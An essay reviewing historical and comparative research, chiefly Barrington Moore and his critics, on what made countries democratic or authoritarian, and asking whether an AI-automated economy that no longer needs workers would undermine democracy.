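# Would transformative AI favor democracy or dictatorship? The evidence from the history of political regimes

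## The question, the kinds of regime and the kinds of automation

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. During and after that revolution, many countries extended the vote to workers, and later to most adults, and social scientists still argue about how much industrialization caused this. Some describe a bargain in which factory owners needed workers and governments needed soldiers and taxpayers, so people could ask for a say in who governed in return for their cooperation. If machines do the work, and owners and rulers no longer depend on most people for production or defense, do they still have a reason to accept elections that they might lose?

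The answer depends partly on whether the bargain explains the past. People who hold power do not usually give it away, so the spread of the vote needs explaining. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of the research, finds three reasons why sharing power may have benefited the elite. Economic growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor, which made redistribution less frightening to the rich. Wars required mass armies and higher taxes. Industry came to rely on educated workers. Von Knebel concedes that the gains from an educated workforce took decades to arrive and were spread across the whole economy, so a single factory owner had little reason to give anything up for them. The review also excludes revolutions and covers only transitions that rulers began or helped along, a sample that will tend to show democracy serving the interests of elites. The bargain is a serious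 hypothesis about how mass democracy came about, but there are competing explanations, and the more they explain, the less the end of human labor would matter.

### Regimes, pluralism and centralization

A regime is the set of rules that decide who holds state power and how they can lose it. In a democracy, most adults choose the rulers in elections that incumbents can lose. In an authoritarian regime, nobody can remove the rulers through fair elections, though many dictatorships still hold elections. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, tests whether an election is fair by whether its result is uncertain, so if everyone knows before the vote who will win, somebody has rigged it.

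Boix also explains why anyone accepts such a system. The losers of an election have to live with policies they dislike, and they will do so only while they expect to gain more from continued elections than from backing a dictatorship, given the difficulty of imposing one. Researchers can therefore examine whether AI would change how much the losers stand to lose, or how easily one group could shut the others out.

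Elections are only part of what people want to protect. In a pluralist order, several independent groups, such as courts, churches, unions, companies or regional governments, hold power that none of the others can easily take away. Britain in 1800 was quite pluralist, although fewer than one adult in ten could vote. Landowners, merchants, judges and the established church were each secure in their own sphere.

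Centralization means concentrating decisions or resources in a few hands, and it can happen under any regime. In 1986 Margaret Thatcher's government used an ordinary act of Parliament to abolish the Greater London Council, the elected government of the British capital. Few democracies give the center that much power, but British voters could still remove the governing party, as they did in 1997. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. Its constitution leaves each emirate in control of its own oil and gas, but voters cannot remove any of the rulers.

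The distinction matters for AI because much of the concern is about who will own it, which is a question of centralization. Boix thinks ownership could become either concentrated or dispersed. If AI is expensive to develop and deploy, capital may end up with what the economist James Meade in 1964 called "a limited number of exceedingly wealthy property owners". If AI makes machines cheap, almost anyone could set up an automated workshop, and the economy might come to resemble the networks of craftsmen in European towns before industrialization. Concentrated ownership would weaken a pluralist order but would not by itself end elections. Anyone who argues that it leads to dictatorship has to explain how the owners, or a government allied with them, would use that wealth to gain control of the state.

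### Three claims about AI and democracy

People who warn that AI threatens democracy may mean that fewer dictatorships will become democracies, that more democracies will fall, or that democracies will work worse while they last. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true without the others.

The claim about new democracies mostly concerns poorer countries. Several of them industrialized by offering cheap labor to foreign manufacturers. Boix points out that companies have no reason to put a factory full of robots where wages are low, so they may move production back to the rich countries where their customers live. In countries that lose their factories this way, growth could stall and the middle class could shrink, which would make a successful push for democracy less likely.

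Boix is more hopeful that existing democracies will survive, at least in rich countries. Wealth has been associated with stable democracy, and elections give politicians a reason to fix whatever is hurting voters, whether by paying for retraining or slowing the technology down. Boix calls this re-equilibration. Von Knebel is less sure that wealth will be enough, and cites a 2021 study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues. They found that economic development made a slide toward autocracy less likely to begin but gave no protection once it was under way, and that only about a fifth of the democracies that began to slide avoided breakdown.

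The repair mechanism also depends on the quality of democracy, because it works only if politicians answer to voters. Until the early 1990s, according to Boix, the richest 0.01% of American households gave between 10% and 15% of all contributions to federal election campaigns. By 2012 they gave 40%, four times as much as the trade unions. Nobody lost the right to vote in those years, and incumbents continued to lose elections. Boix worries that the owners of AI will have more money to spend on campaigns, and less reason than earlier employers to support public schools and health care, because they will hire so few of the people who use them. Such a decline in quality could disable the repair mechanism and so make a later breakdown more likely.

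The historical evidence is more relevant to some of the three claims than to others. Most of the classic research is about how democracies arose. Even if workers' bargaining power helped create democracies, losing it would not necessarily end them, because by then parties, courts and civic groups have an interest in keeping democracy, and someone would have to take the risk of attacking them. One would also have to show that democracy still depends on that bargaining power. For this reason, von Knebel treats the survival of democracies separately and attributes it to a different set of advantages: economic performance and innovation, success in war, and better use of information in making decisions. Von Knebel expects AI to erode these too, but that is a separate argument that needs its own evidence.

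### Partial automation, full automation and the labor share

How much of the bargain disappears depends on how much work machines take over. Under partial automation, which Boix calls "quasi-automation", machines replace most labor but production still needs highly skilled people. Under full automation, production needs no human labor. Boix expects partial automation to set the owners of capital and the highly skilled against everyone else. Under full automation, he expects the only division left to be between people who own capital and people who do not, which would put surgeons and engineers on the same side as cashiers. The few indispensable specialists in a partially automated economy could still halt production by refusing to work, whereas a strike in a fully automated economy would have no effect.

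The heads of two AI companies expect something close to full automation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said they think demand for human labor will disappear as AI advances, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

Economists measure the balance between workers and owners with the labor share, the part of national income paid for work. In the United States it was about 64% for most of the postwar period and then fell to about 58%, according to figures Boix collects. Across 59 countries it fell by five percentage points between 1975 and 2013. Full automation would take it to zero. Short of that, a falling labor share need not make workers poorer. If it drops from 60% to 30% while national income triples, total pay rises by half. The labor share is also only a rough guide to bargaining power, because the few thousand people who run a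 country's electricity grid earn a tiny part of its income but could stop most of its economy.

At the end of 2026 AI is improving fast but is still well short of full automation. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and web apps, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the results. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8% (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November (Hinchcliffe 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*). But these projects are self-contained, and Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on such tests would not mean that AI can do a whole profession. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried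 to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the regular work of their own research group. The best two met 65% of the requirements for human staff, and the group would have rejected or revised every piece of work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models the group tested in November, including Fable 5.2, met its standard for employees. None of these tests covers physical work or dealing with people. Many workers also don't yet use the AI that exists. In a nationally representative American survey, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*) found that within most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers use generative AI.

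In 2021, Boix expected a slightly different order of events. He thought partial automation was the more likely outcome and relied on a ranking by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that put drivers, clerks and production workers at high risk of automation and people who develop new ideas at low risk. But Hong and colleagues found the models better at coding and data analysis, which are well-paid skills, than at open-ended tasks that call for judgment. If that pattern holds, a partly automated economy could still need electricians and nurses as well as top specialists. That group would be larger and more ordinary than the one Boix describes, with more votes and perhaps more power to strike.

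### How comparative history works

Comparative-historical analysis explains outcomes by tracing and comparing the histories of a small number of countries. Barrington Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966) is the best-known example. A researcher starts with countries that ended up under different regimes and lists conditions that might explain the difference, such as how strong the landowners were or how early industry arrived. A condition that all the dictatorships had and all the democracies lacked becomes a candidate cause. The researcher then checks whether the candidate had the effect the theory requires in each country, by looking at which groups backed which side, what they wanted, and the order in which things happened. For example, if the theory is that landowners blocked reform, the researcher looks for evidence that they did so.

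Such comparisons are difficult because there are few countries and they differ in many ways. Five conditions, each either present or absent, make 32 possible combinations. Eight countries can cover at most eight of these, leaving at least 24 unobserved, and several explanations will often fit the same eight countries equally well. Countries also influence one another. After 1945 the Allied occupiers did much to shape the new constitutions of West Germany and Japan, so neither country's later democracy is a clean test of a theory about its own social classes. Von Knebel acknowledges a similar weakness in the wider literature. Democracy was rare for most of recorded history, so samples are small, and other factors may explain any patterns in them.

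Researchers still use the method because the alternatives also have limits. Nobody can run an experiment that assigns regimes to countries at random. Statistics on a hundred countries can show that two things tend to occur together, but they reduce each country to a few numbers and usually leave out who acted and why.

That loss is serious for questions about AI. No country has ever run without workers, so no past correlation can show what would happen in one that did. The best one can do is find out how a cause worked and ask whether it would still work. In April 1893 Belgian workers held a general strike for the vote, and within a week parliament agreed to give every adult man at least one vote. The strike was powerful because stopping work did economic damage, which it would no longer do under full automation. In Petrograd in early 1917, soldiers with orders to put down the crowds joined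 them instead, and the tsar abdicated. Automated factories would not have changed that outcome, but an automated police force, which Boix thinks governments may one day have, might have. A statistician could reasonably record both events as mass protest followed by political change, but would then miss the difference that matters most here, which is that the first depended on workers and the second on soldiers.

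Several other kinds of evidence can check or extend what the comparisons suggest. Studies of late industrialization, meaning industrialization that begins after other countries have industrialized and under pressure from them, examine whether catching up quickly favors a strong state. Formal models describe when an elite gains by sharing power, and some of their predictions have been tested with cross-national statistics. The closest historical parallels to an automated economy are states whose rulers needed few workers or few soldiers. More recent evidence comes from AI's effects so far on states, companies and workers. Finally, there are long-run forecasts of democracy's future and the record of how accurate earlier forecasts were.

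## Barrington Moore's comparison of eight countries

In *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Moore (1966) tried to explain why some farming societies became parliamentary democracies as they industrialized while others turned fascist or communist. Russia and China were overwhelmingly agricultural when the communists took power, so Moore doubted the common view that industry itself caused the dictatorships of the twentieth century. He looked for the causes in how landlords and peasants had responded to the growth of markets, sometimes centuries earlier. If he is right, the same technology can lead to very different regimes depending on which groups are already allied when it arrives. That is a reason to be wary of claims that AI in itself favors dictatorship or democracy.

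### Three ways for a landlord to raise cash

Moore's account begins with the medieval manor. Peasants worked part of the land for the lord, who gave them protection and a rough kind of justice in return. They lived on and farmed another part, and both sides used the woods, streams and pasture. Restrictions tied the peasants to the estate so that the lord would have enough labor. The manor met most of its own needs.

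As towns grew and kings demanded more taxes, landlords needed money. Many English landlords turned to commercial farming, especially sheep, and left the peasants to fend for themselves. Most French nobles left the peasants in possession of their plots, and where the nobles produced for the market, they took a share of the peasants' harvest and sold it. In eastern Germany the landowning nobles, known as Junkers, forced free peasants into serfdom to grow grain for export.

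The choice had political effects because it determined how much force a landlord needed. Moore calls farming labor-repressive when landlords use political power to keep a large workforce on the land and take what it produces, with slavery as the extreme form. The alternative is to rely on the labor market. Moore does not claim that workers suffer less under the market, and he thinks Japanese peasants had an easier time than English ones. But landlords who hold their workers by force need the support of courts, police and soldiers, so they have a strong reason to oppose any reform that would give those workers a say in government.

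Prussia is Moore's clearest example, and it complicates the idea that people gain a say when the powerful need their labor. In the mid-fourteenth century, Prussian peasants were fairly prosperous and free. The region's rulers had offered good terms to attract German settlers, so villagers could sell or bequeath their land, take their crops to nearby towns and run most of their own affairs. Then the towns declined, the central authority weakened and an export market for grain appeared. Landlords now wanted labor more than rent. When grain prices boomed in the sixteenth century, they increased the work peasants owed them, took away nearly all their rights to sell or bequeath land and forbade them to marry outside the estate.

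Labor was scarce in Prussia at the time, which might have let the peasants demand better terms, but the landlords tightened discipline to stop them from running away. The landlords had already taken over the village courts, and when some of the peasants rebelled near Königsberg in 1525, the towns gave them little support. Being indispensable helps people only if they can leave or refuse to work, so even when all labor was human, workers did not automatically get better terms.

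### England, France and the United States

English landlords wanted land for sheep more than they wanted workers. They fenced off fields and common pasture, a process known as enclosure, and over several centuries the peasantry disappeared as a class. Landlords who sold wool through the towns shared interests with the merchants, and both groups resisted the Stuart kings' attempts to rule without Parliament. In the civil wars of the 1640s, the parliamentary side defeated Charles I and beheaded him. Because these landlords did not need force to keep workers on the land, they also had less to fear from later reforms.

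Landed families kept running the government through the nineteenth century, but they had to compete with industrialists for popular support. Manufacturers wanted cheap food for their workers and attacked the Corn Laws, which kept out foreign grain, until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Members of the gentry in turn backed laws that limited what factory owners could do. Parliament gradually extended the vote as the two sides competed.

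England might have taken a different road. From the later years of the French Revolution until about 1822, landowners and manufacturers united against radicals. The government suspended habeas corpus, restricted the press and planted informers, and in 1819 cavalry charged a crowd calling for parliamentary reform at Peterloo in Manchester, killing eleven people by Moore's count. Moore argues that this phase passed because manufacturers did not depend on the crown and landlords had no peasants to hold down. England had also long relied on a navy and unpaid local magistrates, so its government lacked the army and royal officials that kings on the continent could use against their subjects. A weak apparatus of repression would still protect people in a fully automated economy, but AI could make a strong one much cheaper to build.

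France had few landlords or merchants like England's. Its manufacturers largely made arms and luxuries for the king and his court, and most nobles took little interest in farming for the market. But they tried to get more out of the peasants, who remained on the land and became angrier. In the Revolution of 1789, peasants and urban radicals broke the nobility's power, violently removing an obstacle to democracy that commerce had removed in England. The peasants stayed, however, and Moore partly blames them for the instability of French democracy over the next century and a half.

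The United States had no king and no peasantry, but the South had a landed class that lived by forced labor. Plantation slavery was a capitalist business that supplied cotton to textile mills, and Moore considers it a much greater obstacle to democracy than to capitalism. Northern industrialists did not join the planters against workers and small farmers, the way German industrialists later joined the Junkers. Moore's explanation is that they had found another partner in the free farmers of the West, who wanted land and would accept tariffs in return. The Union's victory in 1865 broke the planters' hold on national politics. By 1877, though, Northern businessmen had reconciled with Southern landowners, who no longer owned slaves and had acquired business interests of their own. Federal troops stopped protecting Black voters, and the Southern states later disenfranchised most of them.

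### Germany, Japan and revolution from above

Germany and Japan became industrial powers without a successful popular revolution, a path Moore calls "revolution from above." Governments led by aristocrats and officials removed internal trade barriers, imposed uniform laws, set up national schools and armies, and channeled money into industry, while keeping as much of the old social order as they could. His main examples are Otto von Bismarck in Germany and the leaders who took control of Japan in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. Such leaders had to overcome resistance from other aristocrats, and in 1877 the Japanese government put down an armed revolt in Satsuma. The leaders also needed a bureaucracy and police strong enough to resist reactionaries and radicals.

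These governments rested on an alliance between landlords and industry, known in Germany as "the marriage of iron and rye". Heavy industry wanted protection from foreign iron, and later it also wanted orders for warships. The Junkers wanted protection from American grain, which flooded into Europe after the Civil War. Bismarck's tariff of 1879 covered both iron and grain. The partners' interests sometimes conflicted, since more expensive grain meant more expensive food for factory workers, but both wanted a government that would keep socialists and farm laborers under control. Moore takes from Marx and Engels the idea that industrialists too weak to govern alone end up "exchanging the right to rule for the right to make money". The landlords kept much of the right to rule. Prussia, where about three-fifths of Germans lived, weighted votes by taxes paid until 1918.

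German workers' wages nevertheless rose, and Bismarck gave them the first national system of social insurance. They gained considerable material security without control of the government, and the owners of an automated economy could offer everyone else a similar deal.

Japanese landlords left the peasant village intact and sold what they could take from it. The countryside bore much of the cost of building industry, and patriotic appeals and foreign threats helped hold the upper classes together. Moore thinks both governments had set themselves the impossible task of modernizing without changing the social structure. They turned to militarism. After the First World War, both countries had weak democracies in which the landed elite kept much of its influence. When those democracies failed to cope with the problems of the day, reactionaries won the mass support they had lacked, and the result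 was fascism.

The last step is the weakest part of the argument. In the German election of July 1932, the Nazis won about 37% of the rural vote, almost the same as their national share. Moore compared maps of the rural vote with maps of land values and farm sizes, and at first saw no consistent pattern. On a closer look, the Nazis seemed to have done best among peasants whose farms were small and unprofitable for their area. The Junkers had been courting such farmers with militarism and antisemitism since the 1890s, so there is a connection, but it took a depression to turn them into Nazi voters. The alliance of iron and rye is therefore a much better explanation for the lack of democracy in imperial Germany than for Hitler's rise.

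### Russia, China and the comparison with India

In Russia and China the old regimes were large bureaucracies that depended on agriculture and held back trade and industry. Most landlords never succeeded at commercial farming, and there were too few merchants and manufacturers to form an alliance with them like Germany's, though some people tried. There was still a huge peasantry, whose villages the landlords had damaged but not destroyed, and who got little from the landlords in return for what they paid. The peasants supplied most of the force that overthrew the old order, and then became the main victims of the communists who took power.

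Moore uses India to test explanations of why peasants revolt. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, Indian peasants were about as poor as Chinese peasants, and their position had worsened about as much, but they never made a revolution, so poverty alone cannot be the cause. Losing one's land and way of life doesn't explain revolution either, because English peasants driven out by enclosure did not rise in large numbers, while French peasants who were only threatened did. Moore suggests that the organization of the whole society made the difference. Chinese landlords relied on a central state to help them collect rents, so a revolt could threaten the entire system. In India, caste did locally much of what the state did in China, and groups that rebelled against caste rules tended to become one more caste.

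Comparing India with China is enough to show that misery does not always produce revolution, but not that caste prevented one in India, because the two countries differed in many other ways.

India was also a parliamentary democracy, and Moore considered it much more than a facade, even though the country had had no revolution and had barely begun to industrialize. He thought this was partly because the British had relied on Indian landlords while favoring manufacturers in Britain, which drove many Indian merchants into the independence movement and kept them from allying with the landlords. He was pessimistic about India's future. He argued that democracy gave the educated elite an excuse not to overhaul a social structure that benefited it, and the countryside stayed desperately poor.

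### The five conditions and "No bourgeois, no democracy"

Moore lists five conditions that seem to have mattered most for the growth of democracy:

1. a balance between crown and nobility, with neither too strong
2. a turn toward a suitable form of commercial farming, by either landlords or peasants
3. a weakening of the landed aristocracy
4. no alliance of landlords and the urban upper class against peasants and workers
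5. a revolutionary break with the past.

The most famous sentence in the book is "No bourgeois, no democracy." Moore meant that parliamentary democracy has needed a strong and independent class of townspeople. Lawrence Stone, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1967, agreed that this class was essential and compared a modern social history without the wealthy bourgeoisie to *Hamlet* without the prince. But the sentence is a poor summary of the five conditions, which are mostly about landlords. It also doesn't imply that a strong bourgeoisie will support democracy. By 1900 German industrialists were among the richest in the world, and many of them sided with the Junkers.

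Even the countries that became democracies do not all fit the list. English landlords adapted and stayed in power, so they were hardly weak. The French nobility mostly failed to take up commercial farming. The United States had no crown and nobility to balance against each other. Moore himself counted only two of the conditions as met in India, where the departure of the British had weakened the landlords and the merchants had not allied with them. The only condition all four clearly share is that landlords and the urban rich did not form a lasting national alliance against everyone else. Germany and Japan both had such an alliance.

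This makes the fourth condition the best supported of the five, but meeting it is not enough to produce a democracy. No such alliance lasted in Russia or China either, and their revolutions destroyed the landlords and broke with the past at least as thoroughly as the French Revolution did. Judged by the five conditions alone, Russia and China look a lot like France. One difference is that they lacked a sizable urban middle class, which Moore includes in his famous sentence but not in his list.

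None of Moore's five conditions requires the powerful to depend on workers. He argues that ordinary people in England gained the vote because two wealthy groups were competing for their support, and rich groups could still have reasons to compete after machines take over the work. This is a more hopeful account for an age of AI than one in which democracy depends on workers' power to strike. It may be too hopeful, because Moore pays little attention to urban workers, whom later researchers consider central to democratization. The people whom English landlords no longer needed could also eventually find work in towns and factories, where they organized, whereas people displaced by full automation would have no such jobs to move to.

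### How Moore chose his countries and classified their regimes

Only six of the eight countries have their own chapters. Moore had planned chapters on Germany and Russia but dropped them, partly because the book was already long and partly because excellent histories of both had appeared in the meantime. He drew on other scholars' work for his comparisons. His account of fascism therefore has only one full case study, Japan, although Germany is the clearer example of the alliance that is supposed to explain fascism.

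Moore deliberately left out small countries. He argued that they depend on big ones, so the decisive causes of their politics lie abroad. He also wanted to study places where new institutions arose and led to political power, not places that had adopted them from elsewhere. His argument about dependence fits Czechoslovakia, whose democracy ended when Germany dismembered the country in 1938 and 1939. It is less convincing for Sweden, where peasants had their own chamber in parliament until 1866 and nearly all adults could vote by 1921, without a revolution or a civil war. Moore notes that peasants in Scandinavia and Switzerland became part of democratic systems after they took up dairy farming for the towns. Including chapters on these countries would have made it harder for him to argue that democracy usually requires violence and the end of the peasantry.

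Another problem is that Moore's classification of regimes depends on how he defines democracy. He defines its development as a long struggle to restrain arbitrary rulers, replace arbitrary rules with just ones, and give the population a share in making them. By that standard, England was well ahead of Germany for centuries. The order is less clear if the test is whether most adults can choose and remove their rulers. German women first voted in a national election in 1919 and French women in 1945, while many Black Americans in the South could not vote until 1965.

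Moore's result also depends on when he ends each country's history. Germany and Japan count as fascist because he follows them to the 1930s and 1940s, but by the time his book came out, West Germany and Japan were both democracies. He left out small countries on the grounds that the decisive causes of their politics came from abroad, but if the Allied occupation explains the change in West Germany and Japan, the same is true of them. Japan is also a doubtful case of fascism, since no mass party seized power there. Moore acknowledges that mainstream conservatism and military expansion absorbed the Japanese extremists.

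Germany and Japan also resemble each other in too many ways to show which cause mattered most. Both had powerful landlords, an alliance between landlords and industry, and no successful revolution, and both industrialized later than England. Moore describes the three routes more as successive historical stages than as alternatives open to every country, and says that Germany and Japan could hardly have modernized as they did if England had not gone first. He suggests that the alliance of English landlords and merchants arose in a situation that could occur only once. If so, we should not expect the English pattern to repeat with AI companies in the merchants' role.

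Careful comparison still has advantages. A later article in The New York Review of Books, about a study that followed Moore's model to examine revolutions, pointed out that one country's history has no control case and so cannot by itself justify general claims about causes. Moore asks, for instance, why American industrialists did not ally with the planters, a question that might never have occurred to someone who knew only American history.

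### The critics and the replies

In *A critical review of Barrington Moore's Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1973), the sociologist Theda Skocpol objected that Moore's book explains politics too much by social classes and too little by the state. Officials and army officers have interests of their own and do not simply carry out the wishes of landlords or industrialists. In Japan, for example, the Meiji leaders were mostly samurai who had become government officials, and they taxed landowners heavily and abolished the stipends of their own former class.

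Skocpol also thought the book focuses too much on causes within each country and neglects the pressure states put on one another. For example, American warships forced Japan to open its ports before the Meiji reforms began, and Russia's old regime collapsed during the First World War.

Defenders can point out that Moore discusses both issues. He writes that a modernizing government has to become separate from society, and that this is easier than simple versions of Marxism allow. He also thinks that foreign threats, some of them invented by Bismarck, helped to keep German landlords and industrialists together. But neither the independence of the state nor foreign rivalry is on his list of conditions, so the criticism weakens his theory more than his histories. The criticism also becomes more important if AI takes over production and defense. A government that controlled its own automated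 economy and army would depend much less on any social class, so its officials' goals and its foreign rivals' actions would matter more.

By 1976 the book had attracted so much comment that Jonathan Wiener published a thirty-page review of the reviews in *History and Theory*. One dispute was about Moore's terms. Stanley Rothman's *Barrington Moore and the Dialectics of Revolution* opened with Humpty Dumpty's boast that a word means whatever he chooses it to mean, and also criticized Moore's use of sources and his contradictions. Moore had admitted that he used his terms inconsistently, calling a revolution "bourgeois" because of the legal and political order it helped to create, but "peasant" because of who fought in it. He argued that new terms would add to the confusion and that what happened matters more than the labels. But if a revolution counts as bourgeois because it helped bring about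 liberal democracy, the finding that bourgeois revolutions lead to democracy is partly true by definition.

Another dispute was over whether culture explained the differences between countries. Moore had started out looking for cultural explanations but grew skeptical of them. One such explanation is that English nobles took up trade because they cared less about military honor than French nobles did, and that their values explain the later politics as well. Moore doubted that the two groups' attitudes differed enough to account for such different behavior, and noted that the Junkers, whose forebears were conquerors and colonizers, had become grain exporters. Even in countries where most nobles stayed out of commerce, a minority usually went into it when there was a market nearby and a river to carry the goods. This is good evidence that opportunity affected how nobles made their money, but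 weaker evidence about whether they would accept an election defeat, which may depend more on what people believe.

Moore's claims about violence were also controversial. He argued that earlier violence, including the civil wars and the enclosures, had made England's peaceful reforms in the nineteenth century possible, and that countries which avoided revolution suffered in other ways. He did not say that revolutions were good for those who lived through them. India was the obvious test, and Stone considered the results inconclusive. Indian democracy later survived a severe crisis, although India had still had no revolution and most of its people still lived off the land. In 1975 Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency, jailed its opponents and postponed elections, but it held elections in 1977, lost and left office.

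## Later comparisons of classes and regimes, and the analogy to AI owners

None of Moore's eight countries was small or in Latin America. Over the next fifty years, other researchers added small countries, Latin American countries and later the former communist states of Europe, and much of his theory did not hold in the larger sample. The best-supported part that remains is a claim about landlords who need many cheap workers. It is hard to apply to AI, because the owners of an automated economy may need no workers.

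### Landlords, workers and small farmers in Europe

In 1989 the sociologist John Stephens published a test of Moore's thesis on western Europe from 1870 to 1939. Most countries in the region became democracies during those years, and some then became dictatorships. Moore's theory fit the breakdowns of democracy well. Large landlords were powerful in Germany, Austria, Italy and Spain, where democracy collapsed. They were much weaker in Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Scandinavia, where it lasted unless Germany invaded. Britain is the exception, because it stayed democratic even though it had some of the richest landowners in Europe.

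A correlation across countries does not prove that landlords caused the collapse, but there is more direct evidence from Italy. By 1920 farm laborers in the Po Valley had built strong unions, and their socialist allies had won control of many local governments. These election victories made it harder for landowners to get the cheap, obedient labor they wanted, so they paid fascist squads to burn down union offices and beat up organizers.

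Stephens thought Moore had underrated urban workers, and developed the point with Dietrich Rueschemeyer and Evelyne Huber Stephens in *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), which also covers Latin America, the Caribbean and Britain's settler colonies. They argue that industry helps democracy by changing the balance of power between classes. It brings workers together in factories and cities, where they can form unions and parties, and it makes landlords less important. They found that organized workers were the most consistent supporters of democracy, and landlords who needed cheap labor were the most consistent opponents. Capitalists and the middle classes were less predictable, and often wanted the vote for themselves but not for the people below them.

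If they are right, full automation would remove democracy's most reliable supporter. But their explanation depends on workers' ability to organize as well as on employers' need for them. People without jobs can organize too, but they have no workplace to bring them together and they cannot strike.

Gregory Luebbert gave landlords a much smaller role in *Liberalism, Fascism, or Social Democracy* (1991), a comparison of European regimes between the world wars. In countries such as Britain, liberals had cooperated with workers before 1914, and the labor movement remained moderate. Elsewhere liberals were too divided to do this, workers built stronger and more radical movements, and after World War I liberal parties could no longer stabilize the political system. The outcome then depended largely on which side family farmers took. In Scandinavia they made deals with the socialists, as in January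 1933, when Denmark's Social Democrats agreed to help farmers in return for social reforms. In Germany, Italy and Spain, socialists had tried to organize farm laborers, which antagonized the farmers who hired them, and many of those farmers turned to the right.

Luebbert's theory explains where fascism found its voters, which Moore's does not. It also depends less on anyone's labor, because groups of voters can make deals like the Danish one even if nobody needs them to work, as long as elections still decide who governs.

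### How often elites led the change

The political scientist Ruth Berins Collier doubted that workers had been as important as Rueschemeyer and his coauthors believed. In *Paths toward Democracy*, Collier (1999) asked whether democracy was a victory from below or a project that people in power, or on the rise, pursued for their own ends. Much of the evidence is in an earlier paper with James Mahoney, *Labor and Democratization* (Collier and Mahoney 1995), which examined eleven countries that became democracies between 1848 and 1931. The paper concentrated on the last step in each country, often the extension of the vote to workers themselves. Workers should have mattered most at that point, but Collier and Mahoney found that their role was often small.

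| Pattern | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before labor | Reform came before a sizable working class existed | Switzerland 1848, Denmark 1848, Chile 1874 |
| Search for votes | Politicians gave workers the vote to win their support | England 1867 and 1884, Italy 1912, Uruguay 1919 |
| Middle-class pressure | The middle classes demanded reform, and workers usually played a minor part | France 1848 and 1875, Argentina 1912, Spain 1931 |
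| Joint project | Workers' parties demanded the vote and other parties went along | Norway 1898, Denmark 1915, Sweden 1918 |

In England the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli extended the vote in 1867 much further than his Liberal rival William Gladstone had proposed, because he expected many workers to vote Conservative. Seven years later his party won its first clear victory in 33 years. Italy's prime minister Giovanni Giolitti increased the electorate from three million to eight and a half million in 1912 because he wanted support for his liberal coalition and for a war in Libya. Some Italian socialists opposed the reform as a trick to tame them.

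Politicians could also miscalculate. In Uruguay, José Batlle's Colorado party introduced the secret ballot in 1915 and gave illiterate workers the vote, expecting their support. Few of them voted, and the party lost the next election and tried to undo the reform. The rival Blancos, who had done well under the new rules, then helped write those rules into the constitution.

Collier and Mahoney found some of their best evidence in the book by Rueschemeyer and his coauthors, who concede, for instance, that Switzerland had no industrial labor organization when it became a democracy in 1848. But the size of labor's role depends partly on when one counts each country as a democracy. Counting England only from 1918, when nearly all men got the vote, adds it to the cases in which workers mattered, while counting Denmark from 1848 removes it from them.

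Workers were more important in the seven later cases that the two authors studied, in South America, Spain and Portugal between 1976 and 1989. In all of them labor explicitly demanded democracy, and in some its protests made the country so hard to govern that they destabilized the dictatorship. Collier concluded that democracy came about in several ways, through different combinations of classes.

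Most of the early reforms took place where parliaments and elections already mattered, so politicians had a reason to look for new voters. The later dictatorships had shut nearly everyone out of politics. If that difference explains why workers mattered more in the later cases, workers losing the power to strike would most harm people now living under dictatorships. People in existing democracies would still have votes that politicians wanted.

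### Sweden and Chile

Francis Castles challenged Moore in 1973 with the history of Sweden, one of the small countries that Moore had set aside. Sweden's start was unpromising, since the rules of 1866 let the richest taxpayers cast up to 5,000 votes each in elections for the upper chamber. Unions and the Social Democrats held a general strike over voting rights in 1902. A Conservative government then gave men the vote for the lower chamber, but kept extra votes for the wealthy in elections for the upper one. In November 1918, with large protests in Sweden and monarchies newly fallen in Germany and Austria, Conservative leaders gave way because they feared that Sweden would be next.

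Moore could reply that violence in other countries had helped to frighten the Swedish elite, but Sweden had no revolutionary break of its own. It also had something like the German bargain between landlords and industry, as parliament put tariffs on both grain and manufactured goods around 1890. This bargain did not by itself lead to dictatorship, probably in part because Swedish farmers owned most of the land they worked and had their own representatives in parliament, so large landlords could not dominate the rural side as the Junkers did.

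Chile fits Moore's argument less well. Its landlords were strong and had many dependent workers, yet J. Samuel Valenzuela showed that Conservative landowners sponsored the 1874 reform that widened the vote. Liberal officials controlled the state and interfered in elections, and the Conservatives could beat them only with a larger and freer electorate. The officials resisted the reform because they knew that tenants and farm workers tended to vote as their landlords wished.

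How democratic this was is debatable. Chile kept a literacy test until 1970, and landlords could easily check how their workers voted until a new ballot came into use in 1958. But these landowners supported a wider vote when they expected to control the votes. Owners of AI who could cheaply influence voters might also prefer to keep elections, and the quality of democracy would then decline without a dictator taking over.

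### What is left of the claim about landlords

Mahoney (2003), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Comparative Historical Research*, reviewed what such studies had together established about the origins of democracies and dictatorships. He concluded that the evidence was enough to reject Moore's claim that labor-repressive landlords, who hold their workers by political force, systematically block democracy. A weaker claim survived about labor-dependent agriculture, meaning farming that needs many cheap workers, whether or not landlords coerce them. Democracy was less likely to arise and less likely to last where the landlords in this kind of farming were powerful.

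In *Landowners and Democracy*, Albertus (2017) reviews cases in which landlords who relied on coercion blocked democracy, including Guatemala, El Salvador and South Africa. But they also helped bring it about in Chile and Uruguay, and stayed out of authoritarian coalitions in Ecuador, Mexico and Paraguay. Evelyne Huber and John Stephens found that most of the landlords in their study who needed many workers did not use the law to stop them from leaving. Where other jobs were scarce, wages stayed low anyway. Moore's category therefore missed many landlords who had the same interest in a weak and poor workforce.

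The surviving claim is much weaker than Moore's. It is a correlation with exceptions, and Chile also counts against it, because Chilean landlords depended on labor whether or not their methods count as repressive.
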